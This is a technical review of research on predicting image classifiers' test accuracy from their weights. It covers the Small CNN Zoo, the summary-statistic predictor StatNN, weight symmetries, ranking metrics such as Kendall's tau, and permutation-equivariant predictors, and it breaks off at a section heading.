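# Predicting the test accuracy of neural networks from their weights

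## What is being predicted, from what, and how is success measured?

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and outputs one of a fixed list of class names. If the classifier is a neural network, its outputs depend on a large set of numbers, the weights, which a training algorithm adjusts until the outputs agree with the labels on a set of training examples. A large network can memorise those examples, so classifying them correctly is weak evidence that it will classify new images correctly. Practitioners therefore test the trained network on labelled examples kept out of training (held-out data). The share of these that it classifies correctly is its test accuracy. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, so a network that scores 100% on its training images and 90% on held-out ones has a gap of 10 percentage points.

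A small line of research tries to estimate a network's test accuracy from its weights, or at least to rank networks by accuracy, without counting correct predictions on test data. This is partly for practical reasons. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* that developers often release a network without its training data, and a method that needs only the weights still works in that case. There is also a scientific motive. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) admit that testing on held-out images would probably be a very strong competitor to their method. They call accuracy prediction an indirect goal, and mainly hope to learn what training does to weights.

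Test accuracy and the generalisation gap are different targets. A network with random weights gets about 10% of images right on a balanced ten-class problem in both training and testing, so its gap is about zero even though it is useless. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues studied the gap in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), the best-known large study. They trained more than 10,000 networks to a common level of training loss and compared 40 "complexity measures", numbers that should be small when the gap is small. Ranking networks by gap is nearly the same as ranking them by test accuracy when they all fit their training data about equally well, but not when the collection includes half-trained and failed networks.

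### The datasets and the weights

Much of the evidence comes from three small image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017, *Fashion-MNIST*) built Fashion-MNIST as a harder replacement, with the same number of images, ten classes and 28 × 28 greyscale format, but with pictures of clothes, shoes and bags from the online shop Zalando. A simple network that gets about 97% accuracy on MNIST gets about 87% on Fashion-MNIST. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

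The simplest network for such images is the multilayer perceptron. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights going into one layer form a matrix with a row for each neuron and a column for each input. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) uses an MNIST perceptron with 784 inputs, one per pixel, and five hidden layers of 512 neurons. It has one 512 × 784 matrix, four 512 × 512 matrices and a final 10 × 512 matrix, about 1.46 million weights in all.

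A convolutional network has far fewer weights because it uses each one many times. Its neurons are filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image. Unterthiner and colleagues trained a tiny convolutional network with three layers of 16 filters and a final ordinary layer, 4,970 parameters in total. Each filter in the second layer has 3 × 3 weights for each of the 16 incoming channels, so the layer's weights form a four-dimensional array. Methods that need a matrix must flatten this array, for instance into 16 rows of 144, though it can be flattened in other ways.

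A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of identical blocks. Each block has an attention step followed by a two-layer perceptron. In the attention step, three matrices (query, key and value) control how much each patch uses information from the others, and a fourth recombines the result. Most of a vision transformer's weights are therefore in ordinary rectangular matrices, but these matrices play quite different roles.

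### Scores and predictors

Researchers predict accuracy from these matrices in two ways. The first is a weight-only score, which a fixed formula computes without fitting to known accuracies. Examples are the sum of the squared weights and scores based on the eigenvalues of WᵀW, such as the power-law exponent α. The second is a trained predictor. Researchers train a large collection of networks, called a model zoo, measure the test accuracy of each, and fit a regression from weights to accuracy, which they then apply to a network not used in the fitting. Unterthiner and colleagues released an early model zoo, the Small CNN Zoo.

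"Without held-out data" means something different for each kind of method. A weight-only score uses no labelled images, but converting it into a percentage accuracy requires networks whose accuracy has already been measured. A trained predictor needs no labelled images for the new network, but it needs many to measure the accuracy of the networks it is fitted on. Unterthiner and colleagues fitted theirs on 15,000 networks per dataset, all tested in the ordinary way. The complexity measures of Jiang and colleagues may use the training data and are barred only from using a validation set.

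### Why the weights cannot settle the matter

No weight-only score or trained predictor can work for every network and every test, as relabelling MNIST shows. The perceptrons that Mason-Williams and colleagues trained classify 96.8% of test images correctly on average. Suppose every test label is shifted by one, so that pictures of a 3 are labelled "4" and pictures of a 9 are labelled "0". Every formerly correct answer is now wrong, and the networks are right only on images they used to misread as the next digit. Those images are among the 3.2% they originally got wrong, and if the mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, accuracy would fall to about 0.4%. The weights have not changed, so every score and predictor returns the same number as before.

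MNIST uses the same naming scheme for its labels in training and testing, but the weights don't contain this fact about how the test relates to the training. Unterthiner and colleagues build it into their set-up by fixing the distribution that images and labels come from. Each set of weights has one definite accuracy only once that distribution is fixed.

Such an assumption would be needed even with much more information than the weights. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that knowing the complete labelled distribution of the old data and the complete distribution of new, unlabelled images is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new images. Further assumptions about how the labels depend on the images are required.

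The problem remains even when training and test data come from the same source. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) studies estimates of test error that may use both the trained network and its whole training set. Its result applies to families of classifiers whose VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way, is at least twice the number of training examples. For such families, no estimate can be guaranteed to fall within about 12.5 percentage points of the true test error for every combination of training algorithm and data distribution, and the failures cover a large share of these combinations. The limit also applies to methods that use only the weights, since they have less information. The paper concludes that tight estimates require assumptions about the data or the training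 algorithm.

Any success therefore rests on regularities in how people train networks. A trained predictor relies on the new network resembling those in the zoo. The assumption behind a weight-only score often goes unstated, but Wilson and colleagues explicitly assume that the last layer has the smallest weights that reproduce the training labels exactly, and they derive a score from that layer alone. Some terms of the derivation depend on the labels and cancel only in comparisons between networks trained on the same dataset. Their theory thus supports comparing two CIFAR-10 networks, but not estimating the accuracy of either one or comparing a CIFAR-10 network with an MNIST network.

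### Different weights, same network

In the relabelling example, accuracy changes while the weights stay fixed. Accuracy can also stay fixed while the weights change, because very different weights can give exactly the same outputs. For example, a network might have two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, one output and no biases. The first neuron has weights (1, 2), the second has weights (3, −1), and the output adds 4 times the first neuron's value to 5 times the second's. For the input (1, 1), the neurons produce 3 and 2, so the output is 4 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 22.

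If the neurons are listed in the other order, the rows of the first matrix become (3, −1) and (1, 2), the output weights become (5, 4), and the output is still 10 + 12 = 22. Reordering the neurons leaves the output unchanged for every input, a property called permutation symmetry. One hidden layer of 512 neurons has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ orderings, all of which give the same function. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this symmetry for the neurons of perceptrons, the filters of convolutional networks and the units of self-attention.

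The second symmetry, rescaling symmetry, depends on ReLU. Suppose we multiply the first matrix by 10, making its rows (10, 20) and (30, −10), and divide the output weights by 10, making them (0.4, 0.5). The neurons now produce 30 and 20, and the output is still 12 + 10 = 22. Any positive factor b works, because ReLU(bx) = b ReLU(x). In a network with biases, the first layer's biases must also be multiplied by b. Unterthiner and colleagues mention a related symmetry, in which multiplying all the parameters of a ReLU network by the same positive constant leaves accuracy unchanged. This is exact only without biases, because from the second layer on, the weighted sums and the biases grow by different powers of the constant.

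Reordering neurons does not affect a layer's mean, its variance or the eigenvalues of WᵀW, but a predictor that reads the raw weights as one long list receives a different input each time and has to learn to ignore the difference. Rescaling changes any measure that depends on the size of the weights. In the example, it raises the sum of squared weights from 56 to about 1,500 with no change in behaviour. Mason-Williams and colleagues prove that rescaling can push any of a family of popular scores based on matrix norms above or below any threshold, depending on the choice of b. The exponent α is a measure of shape rather than scale. Its standard estimate uses only ratios of eigenvalues, which stay the same when all the weights of a layer are multiplied by a constant. The theorem shows that rescaling can distort scale measures without limit, but how often they fail depends on whether ordinary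 training produces such lopsided networks, which is an empirical question.

### Measuring success

Researchers commonly use three statistics to compare the scores a method gives to a collection of networks with the networks' true test accuracies.

R² compares the method's squared error with that of a baseline that always predicts the average accuracy. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than the baseline, and negative values mean worse. A score computed from the weights alone is not in units of accuracy, so researchers first fit a straight line from score to accuracy and compute R² for the line's predictions.

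The other two measures depend only on order. Spearman's correlation replaces accuracies and scores by their ranks and correlates the ranks. Kendall's τ is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the total number of pairs. Take four networks with accuracies of 90, 92, 94 and 96%, and a method that scores them 1, 3, 2 and 4. Only one of the six pairs, the 92% and 94% networks, is in the wrong order, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Spearman's correlation for the same ranking is 0.8. A method that ranks the worst network first and keeps the rest in order gets τ = 0 but a Spearman correlation of −0.2, because Spearman's formula squares the distance by which each network is out of place. τ is easier to interpret because, as *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) notes, the share of wrongly ordered pairs is (1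 − τ)/2, which is one in six in the first example.

A predictor can have a high τ and a low R². One that guesses 5 points too low for each of the four networks ranks them perfectly, so its τ is 1, but its R² is −4. This happens in practice when a predictor fitted to networks trained on one dataset is tested on networks trained on another, where accuracies are lower or higher overall, so Unterthiner and colleagues switch to τ for such tests. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026), which compares many of the current trained predictors, also reports their performance in τ.

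A τ value is hard to interpret without knowing how much the networks differ in accuracy. A predictor whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point will almost never misorder two networks that are 20 points apart, but it will misorder two that are half a point apart about 36% of the time. If accuracies and errors are both normally distributed, the expected value is τ = (2/π) · arctan(σ/s), where σ is the standard deviation of the accuracies and s is that of the errors.

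σ varies widely between real model zoos. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (Städeli, Meynent and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 22.8 points for a zoo of CIFAR-10 vision transformers and less than 1 point for some zoos of CIFAR-10 convolutional networks. By the formula, a predictor of the same quality would get a τ of about 0.97 at the first spread and at most 0.5 at the second. For this reason, Städeli and colleagues also count rank reversals during training without the pairs that are less than 2 points apart. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (Li, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same effect in a related field, the ranking of network designs before any training. Many of the scores used there correlate much worse with test accuracy when only high-accuracy designs are compared.

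A varied collection can also make a method look better than it is. If deeper networks in a zoo happen to generalise differently, any measure that tracks depth will get a respectable τ. Jiang and colleagues calculated that, in their collection, a measure that tracks depth perfectly and guesses at random between networks of equal depth would get τ = 0.362. This fell to 0.11 when they computed τ only within groups of networks that differ in a single training setting, and then averaged over the settings.

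### The yardstick of ordinary testing

The alternative to all these methods is to test the network on some labelled images. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent images is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 1,000 images and 90% accuracy, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval is roughly 88 to 92%. With the 10,000 test images of the standard datasets, the standard error falls to 0.3 points. A predictor with a typical error of 2 points is therefore less accurate than a test on 1,000 labelled images, which takes seconds for a small classifier.

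Testing on labeled images is an even stronger competitor when the goal is to rank networks, because two networks can be tested on the same images. Yadav and Bottou (2019) explain in *Cold Case* that only the images that exactly one network classifies correctly then affect the comparison. Suppose there are 25 such images in a test set of 1,000. By their formula, a split of 17 to 8 is enough to call one network better with 95% confidence, which is a difference in accuracy of 0.9 percentage points. If the two networks were tested on separate sets of 1,000 images and had accuracies near 90%, the difference would need to be more than 2 points.

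Test accuracy is an estimate, and repeated use of the same test set can make it too optimistic. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed 50,000 MNIST test digits that the dataset's creators had prepared but never released. A classic convolutional network had an error rate of 1.08% on these digits, against 0.82% on the official 10,000. The ranking of classifiers changed much less than their error rates, which Yadav and Bottou attributed to testing every classifier on the same images.

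## How much do simple statistics of the raw weights reveal?

The 2020 study by Unterthiner and colleagues, which opened this line of work, found that a few summary statistics of each layer's weights predict test accuracy almost perfectly within a large collection of networks that share an architecture and a dataset. These statistics contain no information about how the weights are arranged. The networks were tiny even for their time, and predictors that read all the weights have since outperformed the study's method. But researchers still use its dataset as a benchmark and its method, usually called StatNN, as a baseline, as in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024).

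### The Small CNN Zoo

All networks in the Small CNN Zoo share the 4,970-parameter convolutional design described earlier. After the third convolutional layer, an averaging step reduces the output of each of its 16 filters to one number, and the final dense layer turns these 16 numbers into ten class scores. The first layer has 144 filter weights and 16 biases, the second and third each have 2,304 filter weights and 16 biases, and the final layer has 160 weights and 10 biases. The averaging step lets the same network take images of different sizes, and converting all images to greyscale gives every dataset one input channel. The datasets are MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers.

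Networks this small can't do well on the harder datasets. The best reached 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 78% on SVHN. The smallest convolutional networks that Unterthiner and colleagues knew to exceed 90% on CIFAR-10 had about a million parameters, 200 times as many, and took colour images as input.

For each dataset, they drew 30,000 random combinations of training settings and trained one network with each. The optimiser, the rule that turns errors on training images into weight updates, was plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam or RMSProp. The learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, ranged from 0.0005 to 0.05, and the variance of the random initial weights from 0.001 to 0.5. The activation function was either ReLU or the S-shaped tanh. The type of initialisation, the penalty on large weights, the dropout rate (the share of neuron outputs switched off at random during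 training) and the fraction of the training images used also varied. Every network trained for 86 epochs (passes over its training data), even if it was not learning.

Discarding runs that broke down numerically left 119,981 networks. The notes to the code, *dnn predict accuracy*, list nine saved checkpoints for each network, at epoch 0 (before training) and after epochs 1, 2, 3, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 86. Counting every checkpoint, the zoo holds over a million sets of weights.

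Training with random settings produces many inaccurate networks. On the three balanced datasets, the distribution of test accuracy has a peak at about 10%, the guessing rate. On SVHN the peak is at a higher accuracy because many networks give every image the most common label, which is right for about 19% of images.

### From 4,970 weights to 56 numbers

The weights and biases of each of the four layers are treated separately, which makes eight groups. The features for each group are its mean, variance, minimum, lower quartile, median, upper quartile and maximum. For example, if the ten biases of the final layer are −0.5, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, their mean is 0, their variance is 0.078, and the other five features are −0.5, −0.175, 0, 0.175 and 0.5. The eight groups together give 8 × 7 = 56 features per network.

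Unterthiner and colleagues fitted three kinds of predictor to these features. The simplest was a weighted sum mapped to the range from 0 to 1. The second was gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The third was a neural network with three to nine layers. They tried 1,000 configurations for each combination of predictor, features and dataset, chose the best by cross-validation on half of the networks, and used the other half only once, for the final score.

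The linear model was clearly the worst. Using the 56 statistics, it had an R² of 0.920 for MNIST, 0.804 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.727 for CIFAR-10 and 0.852 for SVHN. The boosted trees reached 0.993, 0.993, 0.984 and 0.986, and the neural network came within 0.004 of them on every dataset. So the relation between the statistics and accuracy is strong but far from linear. The table gives the R² of the boosted trees for several kinds of input.

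| Input to the predictor | Numbers per network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights and biases | 4,970 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| Final layer's weights and biases | 170 | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.967 |
| Seven statistics of the whole network | 7 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| Sum of absolute values, per group | 8 | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.960 | 0.967 |
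| Seven statistics per group | 56 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| The same, final layer only | 14 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| The same, first and final layers | 28 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.971 |

The squared errors in the paper imply that the CIFAR-10 accuracies have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so an R² of 0.984 means a typical error of 12 × √0.016, or about 1.5 points. The MNIST accuracies have a standard deviation of about 30 points, so the typical error is larger, about 2.5 points, despite the higher R² of 0.993. If the error is similar across the accuracy range, the MNIST predictor is about as precise for a 90%-accurate network as measuring its accuracy on 150 labelled digits.

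The method also works for perceptrons. Unterthiner and colleagues trained 10,000 of them on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on SVHN, with hidden layers of 8, 16, 32 or 64 neurons. A random forest of only 32 decision trees, fitted separately for each dataset and layer size, ranked unseen networks of the same kind with a Kendall's τ between 0.905 and 0.942. The same kind of predictor has some success on datasets and larger networks it was not fitted on, but it is less accurate there.

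### Why 56 statistics beat all the weights

The statistics predict accuracy better than the full list of weights does, even though they are computed from those weights. The paper gives two reasons. Computing percentiles requires sorting, which neither boosted trees nor a modest neural network can easily do. And fitting a function of 56 numbers takes fewer examples than fitting a function of 4,970.

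Permutation symmetry is a third reason, since reordering the filters changes the list of weights but none of the 56 statistics. The Small CNN Zoo probably understates its effect because, according to the notes to the code, every network used the same random seed, 42. Networks with the same type of initialisation therefore start from closely related random weights, so a given position in the list is more likely to play the same role in each. There was a good reason to use one seed, since several seeds per configuration could put near-copies of a network in both the fitting half and the testing half.

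Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022), in *Model Zoos*, measured how much the seeds matter. They trained small convolutional networks with the same grid of settings, once with ten fixed seeds reused across the grid and once with freshly drawn seeds, and fitted linear predictors. With fixed seeds on MNIST, the raw weights gave an R² of 0.665 and the layer statistics 0.701. With fresh seeds, the raw weights dropped to −0.112, while the statistics stayed at 0.694. On CIFAR-10 the raw weights dropped less, from 0.670 to 0.501, and the statistics again hardly changed (0.879 and 0.880). Networks found in practice don't share seeds, which gives the statistics a practical advantage.

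### Which layers and statistics carry the signal

The final layer is the most informative. Its 170 parameters alone predict accuracy almost as well as all 4,970, and the boosted trees trained on all the parameters used these most often, with the biases slightly ahead of the weights. Of the three convolutional layers, the first is the most informative. Statistics of the first and final layers predict accuracy as well as the raw weights do, and adding statistics of the two middle layers helps a little.

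The sizes of the weights contain most of the information about test accuracy. The sums of absolute values in each group, eight numbers in total, predict accuracy with an R² between 0.960 and 0.983.

Finding a simple rule was harder. Unterthiner and colleagues tried the importance scores of the trees, a regression method that discards unhelpful features, and tests of one feature at a time, but none gave a consistent picture. They then looked through the CIFAR-10 networks by hand and noticed that the range of the biases (maximum minus minimum) in the first and final layers often went up with accuracy. When the two ranges are plotted for networks trained with Adam or RMSProp, the networks form two groups, one that performs well and one near chance. The largest bias in the final layer is below 0.1 in every network in the near-chance group and above 0.1 in all the others. All biases start at zero,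 so the final layer's biases in the near-chance networks never rose far above their starting point.

The paper also tests how sensitive the boosted trees that read raw CIFAR-10 weights are to changes in those weights, by altering the weights of 1,000 networks and recording how far the predictions move. Multiplying all the weights by 10 moved the predictions by 4.7 points on average, and dividing them by 10 moved the predictions by 11.4 points, almost as much as the standard deviation of accuracy in the whole collection. Neither change would affect how a ReLU network without biases classifies its inputs. Small weights are typical of a network that has learned little, and the predictor seems to have learned that association.

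### Failed runs and good runs

A predictor can get a very high R² just by telling failed networks from working ones. Imagine a collection in which 20% of the networks fail and get 10% on MNIST, while the rest average 97% with a standard deviation of 3 points. A predictor that assigns 10% to the failed networks and 97% to all the others would get an R² of 0.994, about the score in the table, but it could not rank any two working networks. Its τ would be about 0.32, because it would order only the 32% of pairs that contain one failed and one working network.

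The actual predictor does much more than tell failures from successes. Its τ on unseen networks from the same collection was 0.92 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.85 for SVHN, so it ordered between 92 and 97% of pairs correctly. Telling failures from successes could not produce such high values of τ in the imagined collection. But some pairs are easy to order, because the networks that learned something still differ widely in accuracy. The MNIST networks mostly score above 60%, for example, and it is not difficult to rank a 70% network below a 95% one. If the typical error of 2.5 points applied throughout, the predictor would misorder two networks one point apart about 39% of the time.

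*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) tested whether layer statistics still predict accuracy once the poor networks are removed. On 62,756 checkpoints of a two-block transformer trained on MNIST, the predictor based on these statistics got a Kendall's τ of 0.881. Removing the networks below 20, 40, 60 and 80% accuracy lowered τ to 0.872, 0.868, 0.860 and 0.856, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose only from about 6 to 7%. On a second collection, trained to sort news articles by topic, τ fell from 0.841 to 0.812. This is good evidence that the statistics order working networks too. But 80% is a low cutoff for MNIST, where an ordinary multilayer perceptron gets about 97%, and the result does not settle how well the statistics rank networks between, say, 96 and 98%.

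Part of the predictable variation in accuracy comes from how long the networks have trained. *Model Zoos* includes collections in which all networks have the same settings and differ only in their seed. In one such collection, trained on MNIST, the final accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The layer statistics still predict accuracy with an R² of 0.987, because the benchmark pools snapshots from different stages of training. They also predict a snapshot's epoch with an R² of 0.978. Since later snapshots are more accurate, a predictor can score well by estimating training time, even if it cannot identify the better of two finished networks. The Small CNN Zoo looks like a more demanding test in this respect, since all its networks trained for the same number of epochs.

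### Training accuracy or test accuracy?

Unterthiner and colleagues saw no overfitting in their zoo, even among networks trained on a tenth of the images, and they attribute this to the small architecture. Because training and test accuracy are nearly equal, a predictor of test accuracy in this zoo also predicts training accuracy, and it is impossible to tell from these data which of the two it tracks. Unterthiner and colleagues expect the zoo to be more useful for learning how networks train than for learning why they generalise.

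Direct attempts to predict the generalisation gap support this caution. *Hyper-Representations* (Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth, 2021) fitted linear models to the same layer statistics on the Small CNN Zoo, using checkpoints from all stages of training. Across the four datasets, R² was between 0.785 and 0.829 for test accuracy and between 0.244 and 0.422 for the gap. In *Model Zoos*, with fresh seeds and varied settings, the MNIST figures were 0.694 for accuracy and 0.137 for the gap. Part of the difference arises because the gaps are small, so noise in measuring the two accuracies can swamp the real variation. The statistics predict how well a network has learned much better than how much it has overfitted.

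### Training settings leave marks in the weights

In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) used a network's weights to predict how it was trained rather than how accurate it is. They trained 16,000 convolutional networks, each with 20,000 to 390,000 weights, on five image datasets and saved 20 snapshots of each network during training. They then trained other models, called meta-classifiers, to identify the dataset, optimiser, activation function and other settings from the weights alone.

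One meta-classifier, a deep network, took as input all 92,868 weights of networks with a fixed architecture. Another, a linear classifier, used only summary statistics: the mean, variance, skewness and five percentiles of each type of weight in each layer, and the same eight for the differences between neighbouring weights. The linear classifier performed nearly as well as the deep one, especially at identifying the dataset, optimiser and activation function. A deep meta-classifier could also identify many settings from a random stretch of only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a network.

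Different statistics revealed different settings. The optimiser was detectable mostly from the biases of the convolutional layers, and the dataset from the extreme values of the differences between neighbouring weights in the first layer, which reflect how strongly its filters respond to edges. The activation function was detectable from running averages stored by batch normalisation, a rescaling step that the Small CNN Zoo does not use.

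Eilertsen and colleagues removed the failed runs before this analysis, such as every MNIST network below 80% accuracy and every CIFAR-10 network below 25%. The marks therefore appear in working networks and cannot be explained simply by a difference between failed and working ones. The researchers also fitted a regression to predict test accuracy from the settings, again without the failed runs. Initialisation had the largest influence, followed by the activation function and the optimiser.

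Weight statistics may predict accuracy partly because they reveal training settings, which affect both the weights and the accuracy. In the Small CNN Zoo, networks trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD did much worse than those trained with Adam or RMSProp, so detecting the optimiser helps predict accuracy. The two groups also look different in a plot of their bias ranges. *Hyper-Representations* reports that linear models on the layer statistics of the MNIST networks identified the activation function in 81% of cases, the initialisation in 72% and the optimiser in 65%, compared with about 50%, 20% and 33% for guessing.

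When Unterthiner and colleagues gave boosted trees the settings instead of the weights, R² was between 0.918 and 0.935. On CIFAR-10, the settings left 6.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 1.6% for the 56 weight statistics. No single setting predicted accuracy well, and the learning rate alone gave an R² of at most 0.035. Because the seed was fixed, the settings in principle determine the trained network completely. But a predictor given only the settings would have to learn from 15,000 examples how 86 epochs of training turn out, whereas the weights record the outcome directly.

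Kumar and Najan (2026), in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, tested how much weight statistics improve accuracy predictions once the activation function is known. They took 60 CIFAR-10 and 60 MNIST networks from *Model Zoos*, with four different activation functions, and fitted a linear model to the norms, percentiles and singular values of each layer. On CIFAR-10, the linear model's average error was 7.5 points, against 12.2 for always predicting the overall mean and 8.6 for predicting the mean of networks with the same activation function. Knowing the activation function thus accounts for about three quarters of the improvement over the overall mean. On MNIST, the linear model's error was 1.6 points, worse than the 1.3 points from predicting the mean. With so few networks to fit on, these results are weak evidence of what 15,000 examples would allow, but they show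 how a similar method performs when accuracies are close together and data are scarce.

The statistics have a limit that more data would not remove. Shuffling the filter weights within each layer of a trained network leaves all 56 statistics unchanged, although the network should then classify no better than chance. The statistics can therefore only capture by-products of successful training, such as larger biases and wider spreads of weights. Even the predictor that uses every weight is barely sensitive to such shuffling. In a sensitivity test by Unterthiner and colleagues, shuffling the parameters within the three convolutional layers, with weights and biases kept separate, changed its predictions by only 1.3 points on average.

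Kumar and Najan measured how a gentler version of this change affected real accuracy. They reordered the columns of the final layer's weight matrix and changed nothing else, so each class score drew on the wrong features. The layer's norms, percentiles and singular values stayed the same, but accuracy changed by at least half a point in 49 of the 60 CIFAR-10 networks.

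## Can a predictor that reads all the weights do better?

A predictor given every weight and the neurons it connects could in principle detect the damage that Kumar and Najan did by reordering columns. Having all the weights doesn't guarantee better predictions, though, since in the Small CNN Zoo the 56 statistics predicted accuracy better than the raw weights did. Later predictors either build the symmetries of neural networks into their structure or run the network on artificial inputs and use its responses.

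### Learning neuron order from examples

The simplest predictor that uses all the weights is a multilayer perceptron that takes them as one long list, with separate coefficients for each position. The three layers of 16 filters in a Small CNN Zoo network have (16!)³, or about 10⁴⁰, possible orderings, and the perceptron has to learn from examples to make the same prediction for all of them.

On the zoo itself, it does moderately well. In the full comparison in *Finite Probes Suffice*, its Kendall's τ is 0.878 for MNIST and 0.880 for greyscale CIFAR-10, compared with 0.926 and 0.914 for StatNN. The zoo is probably an easy case because its networks share a random seed.

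Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023) set a harder test in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*. For each MNIST image, they trained a small network, from its own random seed, to predict a pixel's brightness from its coordinates. Such a network is called an implicit neural representation of the image. The task was to identify the digit from the network's weights. A plain perceptron got 17.6% right, where guessing gets about 10%. Adding copies of the networks with randomly reordered neurons to the training data raised this only to 29.3%.

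Navon and colleagues also tried aligning the networks first, reordering each network's neurons to match a reference network as closely as possible. This raised accuracy to 59.0%. At its default precision, the alignment algorithm had not completed one iteration on the MNIST networks after 24 hours, so they loosened the precision and aligned every network to the average of a sample of 1,000. Their predictor, DWSNet, which has the symmetry under neuron reordering built in, reached 85.7%.

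Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, ran similar tests and found that the perceptrons fit even their training data poorly, especially when it included reordered copies. A lack of examples therefore cannot be the whole problem. A perceptron of ordinary size may be unable to represent a function that gives the same output for so many different lists of weights.

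### A layer that respects neuron order

Zhou and colleagues call their predictor a neural functional network, or NFN. Each of its layers takes a set of weight matrices and outputs a set of matrices of the same shapes. The layers are equivariant, which means that reordering the neurons of the input network reorders the corresponding rows and columns of the output in the same way.

Take the weight in row j and column k of the i-th matrix, which connects neuron k of one layer to neuron j of the next. Its new value is a weighted sum of these quantities:

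- the total of each weight matrix in the network;
- the sum of column k of the same matrix (the weights leaving neuron k) and the sum of row k of the previous matrix (the weights entering neuron k);
- the sum of row j of the same matrix (the weights entering neuron j) and the sum of column j of the next matrix (the weights leaving neuron j);
- the old value of the weight itself.

The NFN learns the coefficients of this sum. They depend on the layer but are the same for every j and k within it.

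The two-neuron network from the discussion of symmetries is an example. Its first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), and its output weights are (4, 5). For simplicity, every coefficient here is 1. The entries of the two matrices sum to 5 and 9. For the top left weight, the column sum is 1 + 3 = 4, the row sum is 1 + 2 = 3, the weight leaving the first neuron is 4, and the old value is 1. There is no matrix before the first one, so the term for the previous matrix is zero. The new value is 5 + 9 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 26. The table gives the whole new matrix and the results for two altered networks.

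| Network | First matrix | Output weights | Output for input (1, 1) | New first matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2), (3, −1) | (4, 5) | 22 | (26, 24), (28, 21) |
| Both neurons swapped | (3, −1), (1, 2) | (5, 4) | 22 | (28, 21), (26, 24) |
| Only the output weights swapped | (1, 2), (3, −1) | (5, 4) | 23 | (27, 25), (27, 20) |

Swapping the neurons only swaps the rows of the result. The matrix totals don't depend on order, and the column sums belong to the inputs, which stay in place. Each neuron's row sum and outgoing weight move with it, because a proper swap reorders the rows of one matrix and the columns of the next together.

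The last row of the table is a small version of Kumar and Najan's experiment. Swapping only the output weights produces a different network, but every statistic of each matrix stays the same, so StatNN would predict the same accuracy for both. The NFN layer gives the new network a matrix whose rows are not a reordering of those it gives the original.

An NFN stacks several such layers with ReLU functions between them and keeps several numbers, called channels, for each weight. At the end it averages over each matrix, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. A small perceptron then turns the averages into a predicted accuracy. For convolutional networks, the nine weights of a 3 × 3 filter become nine channels of a single matrix entry.

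For a four-layer perceptron without biases, the layer needs only 34 coefficients per pair of input and output channels, however wide the perceptron's layers are. An unconstrained linear layer acting on 4,970 weights would need about 25 million. Zhou and colleagues prove that every linear layer that respects the reordering of all neurons, including inputs and outputs, has the form above.

The form is too restrictive because the order of pixels and classes, unlike that of hidden neurons, is not arbitrary. A second version of the NFN has separate coefficients for individual input and output neurons, and it is mathematically equivalent to DWSNet, which Navon and colleagues developed for perceptrons. Its number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of inputs and outputs, so for networks with 784 inputs Navon and colleagues first compress the input dimension to 16. The Small CNN Zoo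 has one input channel and ten classes, so the second version is practical there. It also predicts better, with a τ of 0.934 on greyscale CIFAR-10 against 0.922 for the more restrictive version.

Navon and colleagues also predicted accuracy, using 200 Fashion-MNIST perceptrons with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. DWSNet had a lower error than the alternatives they tested. But they trained all the perceptrons with the same settings and got a range of accuracies by saving each one every two training steps, so a predictor may again do well just by estimating training time.

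Neural functional transformers, from the same group as the NFN, replace its plain sums with attention, so that each weight can draw more on some weights than on others. They got a τ of 0.926 on greyscale CIFAR-10, slightly below the NFN.

### Networks as graphs

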